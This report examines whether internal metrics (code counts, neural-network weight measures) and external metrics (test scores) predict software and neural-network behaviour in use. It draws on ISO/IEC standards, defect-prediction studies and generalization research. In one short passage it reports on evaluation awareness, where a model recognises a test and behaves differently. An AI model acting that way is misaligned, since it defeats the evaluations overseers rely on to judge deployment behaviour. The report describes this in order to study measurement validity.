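# Internal, external and in-use metrics: whether measures of a neural network predict its behaviour in deployment

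## What ISO/IEC 9126 says, and how its three tiers apply to neural networks

ISO/IEC 9126 was an international standard for software quality. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued it in 1991, replaced it with a four-part revision in 2001, and have since withdrawn that revision. The 2001 text set out three things to measure: the program itself, its behaviour when it runs, and what people manage to do with it. Measuring each was meant to help predict the measurement of the next.

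Developers of neural networks rely on much the same expectation. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large collection of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Developers usually have to decide whether to release a network before any customer has used it, when they have its weights and some test scores. They want to know how the network will behave inside a product and how it will affect the people who use it. How well the weights and scores predict this is an empirical question, and the old standard provides clear terms for asking it.

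### Three places to measure a program

Part 1 of the revision (ISO/IEC, 2001) defines the tiers by what the evaluator looks at. An internal metric measures the product itself, typically from a specification or source code, without running anything. An external metric measures how the running system behaves, usually in testing, "in a simulated environment with simulated data". Quality in use is how far specified users reach their goals with the product in a specified context, so it can only be assessed for particular people doing a particular job in a particular setting. It is divided into effectiveness, productivity, safety and satisfaction.

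A program's quality can differ greatly from one tier to another. *Software Engineering Metrics* (Kaner and Bond, 2004) describes a word processor that Gutenberg Software published for the Apple II in 1981, before mice were common. Users typed two-letter commands: LL scrolled by lines, LS scrolled by sentences and DL deleted a line, but DS deleted the entire screen. Some users who were scrolling by sentences typed DS to delete a sentence they disliked. They lost a screenful of text, which might include equations that had taken hours to lay out, and they could not undo the deletion.

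Counting the statements and branches in the source code that interprets these commands would give an internal metric. Running the program, typing every command in the manual and counting the ones that misbehave would give an external metric. DS passes this external test, since it does exactly what the manual describes. Measuring quality in use requires writers with documents to finish, and for them DS was a disaster. Kaner and Bond use the case to ask whether data loss that the designers intended counts as a failure at all. ISO/IEC 9126 mostly resolves the question, because a command can pass its external test and still have poor quality in use.

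Evaluators can measure many qualities at more than one tier. The final draft of Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2000) gives the example of reliability. Evaluators can measure it externally by counting failures over a period of running time, or internally by reading the specification and source code to judge how well the program would tolerate a fault.

### What the standard claims, and what it takes back

The published text links the tiers in several places, with varying strength. According to clause 5, appropriate internal attributes are a "pre-requisite" for the required external behaviour, and appropriate external behaviour is a prerequisite for quality in use. The same clause adds that evaluators can apply internal metrics to specifications or source code and use the results to predict the values of external metrics. The wording is strongest in clause 6, which describes what a program can do as "determined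 by" internal attributes that an evaluator can measure.

Part 3, the catalogue of internal metrics, goes further in its statement of scope. In the text reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, it defines internal metrics "for quantitatively measuring external software quality". The wording may be a mistake, because ISO/IEC (2003) used the same phrase in Part 2, which covers external metrics and where it makes more sense. Even so, the phrase fairly describes why people wanted internal metrics.

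Because of wording like this, people often summarise ISO/IEC 9126 as saying that internal quality determines external quality and external quality determines quality in use, which is a much stronger claim than the text makes. In the standard's diagram of the three tiers, the forward arrows are labelled "influences" and the backward arrows "depends on", and the context of use also affects the last tier. Clause 7 rules out the stronger claim by stating that evaluators normally need measures at all three levels, because meeting the criteria at one level is "not usually sufficient" to ensure meeting them at the next.

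In a note to clause 5, ISO/IEC 9126 concedes that the state of the art did not yet provide all that prediction required, and calls for more technology to show how internal quality, external quality and quality in use correlate. The link on which the scheme's practical value depends was therefore still partly a matter for research in 2001. The catalogues of metrics were also provisional. ISO/IEC issued Part 2 as a technical report, expressly not as an international standard, so that people could gain experience of using it.

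The annex on metrics in the ISO/IEC final draft acknowledges more openly than the main text that the correlation between internal attributes and external measures "is never perfect". It leaves evaluators to learn the effect of each attribute from experience, in the particular context where the software runs. It adds that it is generally difficult to design a rigorous theoretical model that strongly relates internal metrics to external ones. The annex still asks that an internal metric have predictive validity, meaning that it should correlate with some external measure people care about. This requirement is sensible, and it means that a metric's inclusion in the catalogue is not enough to justify using it.

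### Determination, necessity and prediction

Discussions of the standard tend to run together three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that a program's internals and its environment together determine what it does. This is nearly a truism for ordinary code, and it also holds for neural networks. If θ is the weights, x is the input, and c is everything else that affects a run, such as the surrounding software, the settings, the hardware and any random numbers the program draws, then the output is y = f(θ, x, c). A measure of θ that fails to predict behaviour does not refute this claim, because the measure has left out something that matters.

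The word "pre-requisite" means that appropriate internals are necessary for the required behaviour. This claim is ambiguous because it depends on what "appropriate" means. If appropriate internals are whichever ones produce the required behaviour, the claim is true by definition and useless. If they have specific properties, such as short routines with few branches, a single tangled program that works well is a counterexample.

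Even if a necessity claim of the definite kind held, it could be nearly useless for prediction. Suppose that 80 of 100 programs pass an internal check and that ten succeed with their users, all of them among the 80. Passing the check is then strictly necessary for success. But a program that passes has a 12.5% chance of succeeding, against 10% for a program picked at random, and the correlation between passing and succeeding is only about 0.17.

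The remaining claim, prediction, is that a chosen metric correlates with some later measure across some population of products. Suppose the Gutenberg word processor's source already contained a routine for deleting a sentence. Pointing DS at that routine would change one name in the code, and the program would stop deleting people's equations. The internals and the behaviour would both change, as determination requires, but every count of statements and branches would stay the same. Conversely, a programmer who reformats a file can change its line count considerably without changing what it does.

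Only the claim of prediction depends on correlation. Testing it requires measuring many products early and late, then checking whether the two sets of measurements correlate. Kaner and Bond call correlation "a weak and risk-prone substitute for a causal model", and they expect distortion wherever a company manages its projects by metrics that nobody has properly validated. A correlation found in last year's products may not hold for this year's, especially if people have spent the year trying to improve their scores on the metric.

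### Finding the tiers in a neural network

A network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output on. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. So there is more to measure in a network than in the software of 2001.

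| What someone measures | Tier | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Internal | The stored network, without running it | Sum of the squared weights |
| Activations | Internal | A run on chosen inputs | Reading of a probe |
| Test scores | External | A run on fixed inputs | Share of exam questions the model gets right |
| Behaviour in the product | External | Live use | Share of real conversations with a false answer |
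| Field outcomes | Quality in use | Live use, and following up what happened | Patients who get the right treatment |

Activations are hard to classify because they lie inside the product but exist only while the model runs. They could count as internal under the ISO/IEC final draft, which lets internal metrics cover properties that evaluators derive from "simulated behaviour". But an activation depends on the input as well as the network. Researchers often read activations with a probe, a small classifier that they train to detect some property, such as whether the network is processing a question about medicine. A probe that works on the inputs its makers chose may fail on others. A measure of the weights does not depend on the choice of inputs, though its connection to behaviour still might.

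Test scores come from offline evaluation, which means testing a model on fixed or recorded inputs with no live users affected. The simplest such test uses new data from the same source as the training data, called in-distribution data. The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the error on training data, so a network that errs on 2% of its training examples and 5% of new ones has a gap of 3 percentage points. Inputs from other sources are out-of-distribution, and a deployed model will usually receive some. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives later. The 2001 ISO/IEC standard similarly warned that quality in the users' environment may differ from quality in the developers' environment, because users differ in their needs and abilities and the machines differ as well.

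Behaviour in the product is easily confused with field outcomes, which are what happens to people or work once the system is in real use. A medical chatbot may give a correct answer, which counts as good external behaviour, but the user is no better off if they misread or ignore it. Companies can measure either with an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. Field outcomes are slightly narrower than quality in use, because a trial with recruited volunteers in a mock clinic can measure whether those volunteers reach their goals but produces no field outcomes.

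Neural networks can also pose a problem that a word processor of 1981 did not. Some models can recognise that they are, or may be, in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises this, its test score accurately measures its behaviour in tests but may be a poor predictor of its behaviour in deployment.

### What a network lacks

Code metrics depend on structure that programmers put into the code. In the ISO/IEC final draft, they count things like source code statements, the flow of data, and the control graph, which is a map of which steps can follow which. These counts can be meaningful because a person wrote the code for a purpose, divided it into named parts and worked from a specification. The standard assumes that developers turn users' needs into external requirements, turn those into internal requirements, and attach a metric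 and a target to each. When a user cannot finish a task, the developers trace the problem back through these requirements to the internal attribute they have to change. In the Gutenberg case, they would find the routine behind DS within minutes.

Internal metrics designed for source code reveal little about how a neural network will behave. The code that runs a network is short and generic, and nearly the same code can translate Finnish or sort X-rays, so counting its branches doesn't show which task the network performs or how well. The task-specific part is in the weights, which nobody wrote or named, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. Often there is no full specification either. Developers use training examples instead, and for a goal like "answer the customer helpfully" nobody could list the correct outputs in advance.

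An inspector can compute many measures from a network's weights, but lacks a reason to think that a high or low value is good. In source code, fewer branches are plausibly better because people make mistakes in code they cannot follow. A measure of weights needs its own rationale, and whether it predicts anything is a separate question. Probes are one attempt to give networks some of the readability that source code already has.

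CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European text of a draft international standard on quality models for AI, says that AI systems may differ from ordinary software by being probabilistic, relying on noisy or incomplete data, or adapting during operation. It defines functional correctness as the degree to which a system gives correct results with the needed precision, and notes that systems based on machine learning "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". An external measure of such a system is therefore a success rate over some set of inputs, and the choice of inputs is part of the measurement. The draft also repeats an expert view that conventional software testing cannot always measure whether an AI system achieves the desired result.

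Anyone who holds a network's weights can copy it exactly and run the copy on a million recorded inputs, which is much easier than recruiting a million writers. This is probably a large part of why AI evaluators rely so heavily on external metrics.

### How to score a prediction

Suppose three models score 95, 90 and 85 on an offline test, and 45, 40 and 35 in use. Did the test predict the result?

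It did so perfectly as far as order goes. Rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures agree on the order of items. For n items without ties, the usual formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here every d is zero, so the rank correlation is 1. If the best two models had changed places in use, Σd² would have been 2 and the correlation 0.5.

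The test overestimated every model's level of performance by 50 points. Calibration is agreement between the predicted and observed level or frequency, not only their order. Whether order is enough or calibration is also needed depends on the decision. A company that has already decided to buy one of the three models can safely pick the top scorer. A hospital that needs a success rate of at least 80 would pass all three on the test and then find that none comes close.

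When a test score overstates how well a model performs in use, the error can sometimes be corrected. If the score is always 50 points too high, one can subtract 50. But nobody knows the size of the gap until a model has been put into use, and the correction works only as long as later models and their users resemble the earlier ones.

Developers also want to know whether a change that raises a model's offline score, say from 90 to 91, will improve the model for users. The natural measure of how well the offline score predicts this is the share of changes for which the offline score and the in-use measure move in the same direction. That share needs a suitable baseline. If 70% of a team's changes help users anyway, always predicting an improvement will be right 70% of the time. A high rank correlation is not enough either, because a test that easily separates a model scoring 40 from one scoring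 90 may not help in choosing between models scoring 90 and 91.

Software engineers arrived at a similar list some time ago. Kaner and Bond summarise IEEE Standard 1061's criteria for validating a metric. "Consistency" means that the metric ranks products in the same order as the quality it represents. "Tracking" means that it changes promptly when the quality changes, and "predictability" means that its value can be used to predict the value of the quality. The standard also requires a linear correlation between the metric and the quality, and the ability to distinguish good components from bad ones. A metric must meet all these criteria in at least a stated percentage of its applications.

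With only three models, a perfect rank correlation would occur by chance one time in six, so the one above is rather weak evidence on its own.

The later measure can also be misleading. Kaner and Bond show that mean time to failure, which the IEEE standard treats as a direct measure of reliability, depends heavily on who is using the product. A program that fails every two weeks fails once per 140 minutes of use for someone who runs it ten minutes a day, but once per 336 hours for someone who runs it around the clock. When an early metric fails to predict a measure like this, the problem may be with the later measure.

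### What replaced the standard

In 2011, ISO and IEC replaced the quality model of 9126 with ISO/IEC 25010, part of a larger family of standards called SQuaRE. They later split 25010 in two. Its new edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers only product quality, under nine characteristics, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25019 (ISO/IEC, 2023), covers quality in use. Both still use the language of prerequisites. In 25010, a product's "interaction capability", meaning what it offers a user to work with, is a prerequisite for usability, which concerns whether users achieve their tasks. In 25019, the context of use is a prerequisite for quality in use, so evaluators have to specify the context again whenever it changes.

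The three tiers remain, though their names are changing. A draft revision of ISO/IEC 25023, the standard for measuring product quality, calls them "inherent", "behavioural" and quality-in-use measures (ISO/IEC, 2026). It repeats the statement about prerequisites almost word for word and recommends, where possible, inherent measures that relate strongly enough to behaviour to predict it. A draft vocabulary for the whole family of standards (ISO/IEC, 2026) still defines measures in terms of "internal" and "external" properties. It also cautions that failures in testing are not the same as faults in the product, since testing cannot find every fault and one fault can cause different failures in different circumstances.

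The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059, the standard for AI systems, appeared in June 2023. Voting on the draft of a second edition closed in March 2026, and CEN gives July 2027 as its publication date. The draft keeps the old scheme and defines a software quality measure as a measure of internal quality, external quality or quality in use. ISO/IEC 25058, a companion document on how to measure these qualities in AI systems, is also under revision.

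The draft of 25023 includes a long table of recommended measures and labels only two of them "inherent" and nothing else. These are conformity to coding rules and acceptable cyclomatic complexity. Cyclomatic complexity is based on the number of independent paths through a piece of code and is probably the best-known code metric, but ISO/IEC puts it in the lowest of three grades of recommendation, which is for measures of "unknown reliability".

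## Ordinary software: code metrics and failures in use

ISO and IEC wrote the 9126 standard for conventional programs, so if internal metrics predict failures anywhere, they should do so in those programs. Software companies can check this because they keep old versions of their code and customers' bug reports.

### Lines, branches and connections

The simplest code metric is the number of lines, usually leaving out blank lines and comments. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent paths through the control graph. This small Python function sets the price of a ticket:

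```
def ticket_price(age, member):
    price = 20
    if age < 5:
        price = 0
    elif member:
        price = 15
    return price
```

The function has seven lines. Its control graph has one box for everything up to the age test, one for the price of 0, one for the membership test, one for the price of 15 and one for the return. Six arrows connect these five boxes. The complexity of a single function is the number of arrows minus the number of boxes plus two, so here it is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. A quicker method is to count the decisions and add one.

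Changing "elif" to "if" would make a four-year-old member pay 15 instead of nothing, but the counts would stay the same, as with the DS command.

Coupling concerns the connections between parts of a program. In many languages those parts are classes, which bundle data with the functions that work on it. *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (Nagappan, Ball and Zeller, 2006) measures a class's coupling by counting the other classes it refers to, for instance as the type of a variable or a parameter. It counts each of them only once, so a Booking class that refers to Customer in four places and Show in one has a coupling of 2.

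None of these counts detects a bug directly. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) gives the usual rationale for using them, which is that tangled code puts a mental burden on whoever has to write, test or change it.

### From counts to a rating

Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser turn such counts into grades in *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability* (2007). They worked for the Software Improvement Group, a Dutch consultancy, and had found the standard's own maintainability metrics of little help. Many of those metrics measure how long maintenance takes, so they show that a system is hard to maintain only after someone has struggled with it.

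Their model grades five properties from ++ down to −−: total size, complexity, duplication, the size of individual functions, and how much of the code the developers' automated tests cover. They don't average complexity, because a typical system has many trivial functions that would hide a few very complex ones. Instead, they sort functions into risk bands by complexity score (1–10, 11–20, 21–50 and above 50) and calculate the share of code in each. A system gets the bottom grade for complexity if more than 15% of its lines are in functions scoring 21–50 or more than 5% are in functions scoring above 50. One system they describe had 16% and 11%, exceeding both limits.

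The grades then determine the ratings for the standard's subdivisions of maintainability. In the worked example, a system scores ++ for size, − for duplication, − for function size and o (neutral) for tests. These four grades determine analysability, which is how easily someone can diagnose a problem. If ++ counts as 2, − as −1 and o as 0, the average is (2 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0, so analysability is neutral.

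This is easy to explain to a manager, and it points to the code that needs work. But the thresholds come from the consultants' experience. Heitlager and colleagues chose thresholds that sorted systems much as experts did, and they do not report any correlation with later failures. They also warn that developers who know they are graded on test coverage may write tests that run the code without checking its results.

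### Customers' failures at Microsoft

Nagappan and colleagues compared code metrics with failures in the field for five Microsoft products or parts of them: Internet Explorer 6, a web server, a messaging component, the DirectX graphics library and the conferencing program NetMeeting. For each module (a binary file built from several source files), they counted the defects behind problems that customers reported within six months of release. They included only non-trivial problems that Microsoft later fixed, and left out requests for enhancements. Then they computed rank correlations between the metrics and the defect counts. For confidentiality, they call the projects A to E without disclosing which is which.

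| Metric, summed over the module | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Class coupling | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.38 |

Nearly every metric correlated with failures in projects B and C, but almost none did in D. In A, coupling correlated with failures but complexity did not. No single metric correlated significantly with failures in all five projects.

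Project D's team already used metrics of this kind to find overly complex code and rewrite it. Its remaining defects were spread fairly evenly across modules, so there was little difference between modules for the metrics to predict. A low correlation in D may therefore be a result of the team's rewriting, and does not show that complexity is harmless.

Nagappan and colleagues combined each project's metrics into a regression model. The models explained between 58% and 92% of the variance in defects in the data used to fit them. The researchers then fitted each model on a random two-thirds of the modules and predicted defects in the rest, five times per project. The 25 rank correlations between predicted and actual defects ranged from −0.88 to 0.91, with a median of about 0.22, and five were negative. The researchers regard these results as confirming that the method works, but the evidence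 looks weaker than that. This is partly because the samples were small. One project had only 30 modules, which left ten for each test, and one badly ranked module among ten can greatly reduce the correlation.

Models fitted on one project mostly failed to predict defects in another. The five projects allow 20 such pairings, and in 16 of them the predictions had no significant correlation with the actual defects. The few successes were among projects B, C and E. Nagappan and colleagues advise against using any complexity metric on a project without first validating it there.

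### Is it only size?

The first two rows of the table are almost the same. Wherever complexity predicted failures, the number of lines predicted them about equally well, so the complexity metric may be an indirect measure of length.

El Emam and colleagues show with invented numbers how this can mislead. In their example, 91 of 110 classes with high coupling are faulty, against 19 of 110 with low coupling, so coupling looks like an excellent predictor. But among the large classes, 90 of 99 with high coupling are faulty and so are 10 of 11 with low coupling, which is 91% in both cases. Among the small classes, the figures are 1 of 11 and 9 of 99, or 9% in both cases. Coupling makes no difference once size is fixed. It looked important because most highly coupled classes were large, and large classes had most of the faults. Size is a confounder, a third factor that produces an association between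 two others.

Partial correlation is the usual way to remove such a factor, and *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) calls it the gold standard for validating code metrics. Suppose complexity correlates 0.60 with defects and 0.90 with size, and size correlates 0.65 with defects. The partial correlation of complexity with defects is

(0.60 − 0.90 × 0.65) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.65²)) = 0.015 / 0.331 ≈ 0.05.

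Controlling for the other metric almost eliminates the 0.60 correlation between complexity and defects. This result is sensitive to small changes, though, because if the original correlation had been 0.65, the partial correlation would have been about 0.20. Separating the effects of two very highly correlated metrics takes a lot of data.

El Emam and colleagues studied 174 C++ classes from a telecommunications framework. The failures that users reported came from 192 faults in 70 of the classes. Total cyclomatic complexity per class had a rank correlation of 0.88 with lines of code. Without controlling for size, an increase of one standard deviation in complexity multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.74. Controlling for size reduced the multiplier to 0.80, which was not significantly different from 1, and reduced the multiplier for coupling from 1.39 to 1.02. Size remained significantly associated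 with faults, but none of the metrics they tested did.

The study could have missed a modest real effect because it covered so few classes and its metrics were so closely related to class size. But Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2014 for most metrics of this type, according to Tahir and Xiao (2021).

Evanco (2003), in a comment on the paper's journal version, objected that size is not a true confounder because it does not come causally before the other metrics. This matters if the aim is to improve the code. If complicated logic leads programmers to write more lines, and more lines bring more faults, then holding size fixed hides part of the harm that complexity does. The objection matters much less for pure prediction, because a metric that adds no predictive information to a line count is redundant whatever the causal order, and a line count is easier to obtain.

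Researchers still disagree about how much code metrics other than size help with prediction. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) cites work by Gil and colleagues in which size was the only useful code metric for predicting maintenance, and several studies in which cyclomatic complexity helped for individual functions.

### Fifteen times the defects

The most striking figures linking code quality to fewer defects come from *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022), which analysed 30,737 files from 39 proprietary codebases. Each file received a Code Health score from 1 to 10, which takes account of problems such as duplication and oversized classes. Files scoring 8 or more averaged 0.25 reported defects, while files scoring below 4 averaged 3.70, about 15 times as many. Resolving an issue took 124% longer in the low-scoring files.

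Tornhill works for CodeScene, which owns the Code Health metric, and all the codebases belonged to its users. The selection criteria are confidential. These are reasons to treat the results carefully but not to dismiss them, since the anonymised data are public.

A bigger problem is that the figure of 15 is per file, with no adjustment for file size. If low-scoring files are much longer, as they probably are because the metric penalises oversized classes, some of the difference is due to longer files containing more bugs. Tornhill and Borg did compare size with the time taken to resolve issues, and found that lines added had a correlation of only 0.13 with it, compared with −0.58 for Code Health. But they report no such check for defects. They also accept that the causation might be reversed, with repeated bug fixes making the code worse.

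The result on time is more interesting here because Heitlager and colleagues read quality in use as including the experience of a system's maintainers, for whom a slow repair is a poor outcome. However, Tornhill and Borg measured the time elapsed between status changes and code submissions, not hours of work.

### Which bugs escape testing

In a newer and much larger study, *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) matched 7,128 defects that surfaced after release with 7,128 that developers caught before release in the same open-source projects. They then compared the functions containing these defects, using measures of the code and its history.

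Escaped and caught defects differed most clearly in the age of the functions containing them. In a random pair of one escaped and one caught defect, the escaped defect was in the older function about 81% of the time for C and C++ and about 69% of the time for Java. In C and C++, functions with escaped defects had also changed more often. Differences in function length and cyclomatic complexity were negligible for both C/C++ and Java, even where the sample was large enough to make them statistically significant.

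Both groups consist of faulty functions, so complexity may still help to find bugs, even though it doesn't help much to tell which ones users will meet. The age result follows partly from the definition of a post-release bug, since the code must have existed long enough to be released. Cotroneo and colleagues sorted the defects with automatic rules about labels, wording and who reported them, but a manual check of 400 found only 12 errors.

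De Rosa and Liguori (2026), in *Will It Break in Production?*, tried to predict escapes in Python projects that their models had not seen in training. They call transfer between projects "notoriously weak". Their best models, which combined history with code metrics, caught 85 to 90% of escapes and had F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.73. The F1 score combines the share of escapes caught with the share of predicted escapes that are real. Half the faults in their data were escapes, so a model that labelled every fault an escape would catch them all and have an F1 score of 0.67.

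### What a defect count leaves out

Fenton and Neil (1999), in *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models*, argue that such models capture only part of the problem, because the number of defects found depends on how hard people looked and how they used the program, as well as on the code. For example, two modules might have 20 defects each, of which testers find 16 in the first, because they test it thoroughly, and 4 in the second, because they barely test it. The first has the worse record before release, but the second reaches users with 16 defects still in it.

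Users may never run into most of a program's defects. Nagappan and colleagues cite a study by Adams of eight large systems in which only 2% of defects would cause a failure more often than once in 50 years. A module with a hundred defects that rarely cause failures can be more reliable than one with a single defect in the login screen. Fenton and Neil prefer models that separately represent how defects get in and how testing finds them, and they sketch one in *New Directions*.

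These are good reasons not to treat a predicted defect count as a forecast of reliability, but weaker reasons not to use metrics to decide where to look for defects. If a company's testing habits and customers stay much the same from year to year, a model fitted to the company's own history partly accounts for their influence, even though it doesn't include them as variables. Nagappan, Ball and Murphy (2006) used data from Windows XP to predict which parts of Windows Server 2003 would fail after release, and did significantly better than chance.

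Meta has used this approach on live code. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a regression model that scores each proposed code change for its risk of causing a severe fault that affects users. The model uses about a dozen measures, including the size of the change, the author's experience, earlier severe faults in the same file and the complexity of the files involved. During sensitive periods, such as Black Friday, Meta holds back the changes with the highest risk scores. In a test on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused severe faults, the 10% that the model scored as riskiest included 27.9% of those 305.

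That is nearly three times better than picking changes at random. Still, the model flagged about 18,100 changes to catch 85 bad ones, so more than 99% of its alarms were false. That error rate is acceptable for deciding which changes deserve a second look, since a needless review takes little effort, but it is far too high for judging whether a particular change is bad. Complexity is only one of the model's inputs, so the result cannot be credited to static code metrics alone.

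### The baseline for neural networks

Ordinary software therefore sets a fairly modest standard. Internal metrics can help a company find the riskier parts of its own products, particularly when combined with the code's history. They often fail when applied to a different project, and much of what they predict can be predicted by counting lines of code.

There is little direct evidence on whether code metrics predict quality in use. Most of these studies count only defects that someone reported and someone else agreed to fix. If a Gutenberg user had complained about the DS command, the publisher could have filed the complaint as an enhancement request, since the command worked as designed. Nagappan and colleagues' criteria would then have excluded it, and the lost pages of equations would not have counted as a failure.

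## Measures computed from a network's weights

A number computed from a neural network's trained weights is the closest equivalent to a line count in software. Researchers have proposed dozens of these measures, mostly to predict the generalization gap without new data.

A simple and accurate alternative to measuring a network's weights is to hold back some data and test the network on it. If a network's true error is 7%, its measured error on 10,000 new images will nearly always be within about half a percentage point of that. A measure of the weights is more attractive when someone has a network but no suitable data, as often happens with models downloaded from the internet. It could also help explain why some networks generalize better than others, which a test score cannot do.

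### What the measures count

The most obvious measure is the number of weights. Large neural networks often have more weights than training examples and still do well on new data, although classical statistics suggests that such models will memorise the examples and do badly on anything else. These networks can memorise, and they reach zero training error even when the labels are assigned at random. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A hidden layer of 32 units was enough to fit the training data, but wider networks made fewer errors on new digits.

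So researchers turned to the values of the weights. The simplest measure is a weight norm, such as the sum of squares:

‖w‖² = w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …

Small weights limit how steeply a network's output can change with its input. In linear models, keeping the norm of the weights (a measure of their overall size) small limits overfitting however many weights there are, and researchers hoped the same would be true of neural networks. A related measure is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input.

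The path norm takes account of how weights combine. It follows every route from an input to an output, multiplies the squared weights along the route and adds up the products:

path norm = Σ over routes (product of w² along the route)

Some versions then take the square root.

Sharpness concerns what happens when the weights change slightly. If L is the error on the training data and ν is a small change to the weights, then

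sharpness = largest value of L(w + ν) − L(w).

A network with low sharpness performs about as well when its weights change slightly. Researchers hope that such a network has learned a broad pattern in the data, which new examples are likely to share.

PAC-Bayes measures combine sharpness with a norm. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They come from theorems that put an upper limit on error. In one version, which Neyshabur and colleagues discuss, someone adds random noise of typical size σ to every weight of a network trained on m examples. Except with probability δ, the noisy network's average error on new data is at most

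L(w) + average rise in L due to the noise + 4√((‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ))/m).

More noise shrinks the last term but raises the middle one. Suppose ‖w‖² is 1,000, σ is 0.1, m is 50,000 and δ is 0.05. The last term is then about 4, so the theorem only guarantees an error rate below roughly 400%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Most bounds for practical networks are also too loose to be useful guarantees, but they might still rank networks correctly.

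Sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures depend on more than the weights, because computing them requires running the network on its training data. But none of the measures in this section requires new data.

### One function, two sets of weights

A tiny network shows a basic problem with norms:

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁·x)

Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁, replaces a negative result with zero and then multiplies by w₂. With weights (1, 1), an input of 3 gives 3. With weights (10, 0.1), the same input becomes 30 and then 3. Both versions give the same output for every input, so they have the same error on any test. But the sum of squared weights is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second, and multiplying w₁ and dividing w₂ by a factor larger than 10 can make the difference arbitrarily large.

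Rescaling the weights in this way, like reformatting a source file, leaves behaviour unchanged, but it can also change a network's sharpness. A common definition of sharpness lets each weight w move by up to α(|w| + 1). With α = 0.1, the slope of the first version can rise from 1 to 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, while the slope of the second can rise from 1 to 11.1 × 0.21 ≈ 2.33.

The path norm survives this change. The network has only one route, and both (1 × 1)² and (10 × 0.1)² equal 1.

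However, some changes to the weights alter the path norm without affecting the network's behaviour. If the network is a classifier that picks the answer with the highest score, halving both weights cuts every score to a quarter without changing its choices, but the path norm falls to 1/16. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the path norm by the square of the margin, which is the lead of the correct answer's score over the next highest. The margin also falls to a quarter, so its square falls to 1/16 and the ratio stays the same.

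Training also makes weight norms hard to compare. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as a network becomes more confident, even after the network has classified every training example correctly. The weights therefore keep growing, and their norm largely reflects when training stopped. Neyshabur and colleagues call it "meaningless" to compare the raw norms of networks trained by different methods. They also found that a bound based on the path norm and the margin could not explain why wider networks did better on the digits.

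The rescaling example shows that the sum of squared weights doesn't determine the generalization gap. The two could still be correlated across networks trained in practice, since people rarely multiply one layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten. Testing for a correlation requires many trained networks.

### Jiang's 2,187 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven settings that affect training, including the network's depth, its width and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Three values for each setting gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and they trained a network for each on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They stopped each run at about the same training loss, because otherwise the loss itself would have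 helped to predict the gap. Repeat runs and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

The study then compared over 40 measures with the networks' generalization gaps, using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. This is the share of network pairs that a measure puts in the right order by generalization gap, minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

| Measure | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order, ignoring ties |
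|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, with changes scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 74% |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 70% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 65% |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 54% |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | 23% |

The spectral bound's predictions were so poor that reversing them would have predicted better than every other measure in the table, though the theory behind the bound gives no reason to reverse them. Most of the bound's predictive power came from the networks' depth.

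Depth causes the same problem for these measures that class size caused for code metrics. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflected only depth, and was otherwise random, would reach a τ of 0.362, almost the same as the path norm. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged the results. The depth-only measure fell to 0.11, but the path norm still scored 0.311 and the best sharpness measure 0.516, so both evidently contained some information beyond depth.

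A harder test is whether these measures predict generalization better than the settings themselves. Practitioners have rules of thumb about which values generalize better, and anyone with the training records can apply them without further computation. Among networks that differed only in dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, the rule of thumb had a τ of 0.969, compared with 0.148 for the best sharpness measure. The rules also predicted better for depth and batch size. Sharpness was clearly better for width and the choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

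All these figures are averages, which can conceal serious failures. Suppose a measure orders 95% of pairs correctly under nine sets of training conditions and 5% under a tenth. Its average is 86%, but it does far worse than chance under the tenth set. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, looked for such failures by testing 24 measures under many different conditions, in 1.6 million ranking evaluations. They concluded that "no measure is robust". Some measures worked under most conditions, and on one dataset of house numbers, several were reliable in about 90% of conditions.

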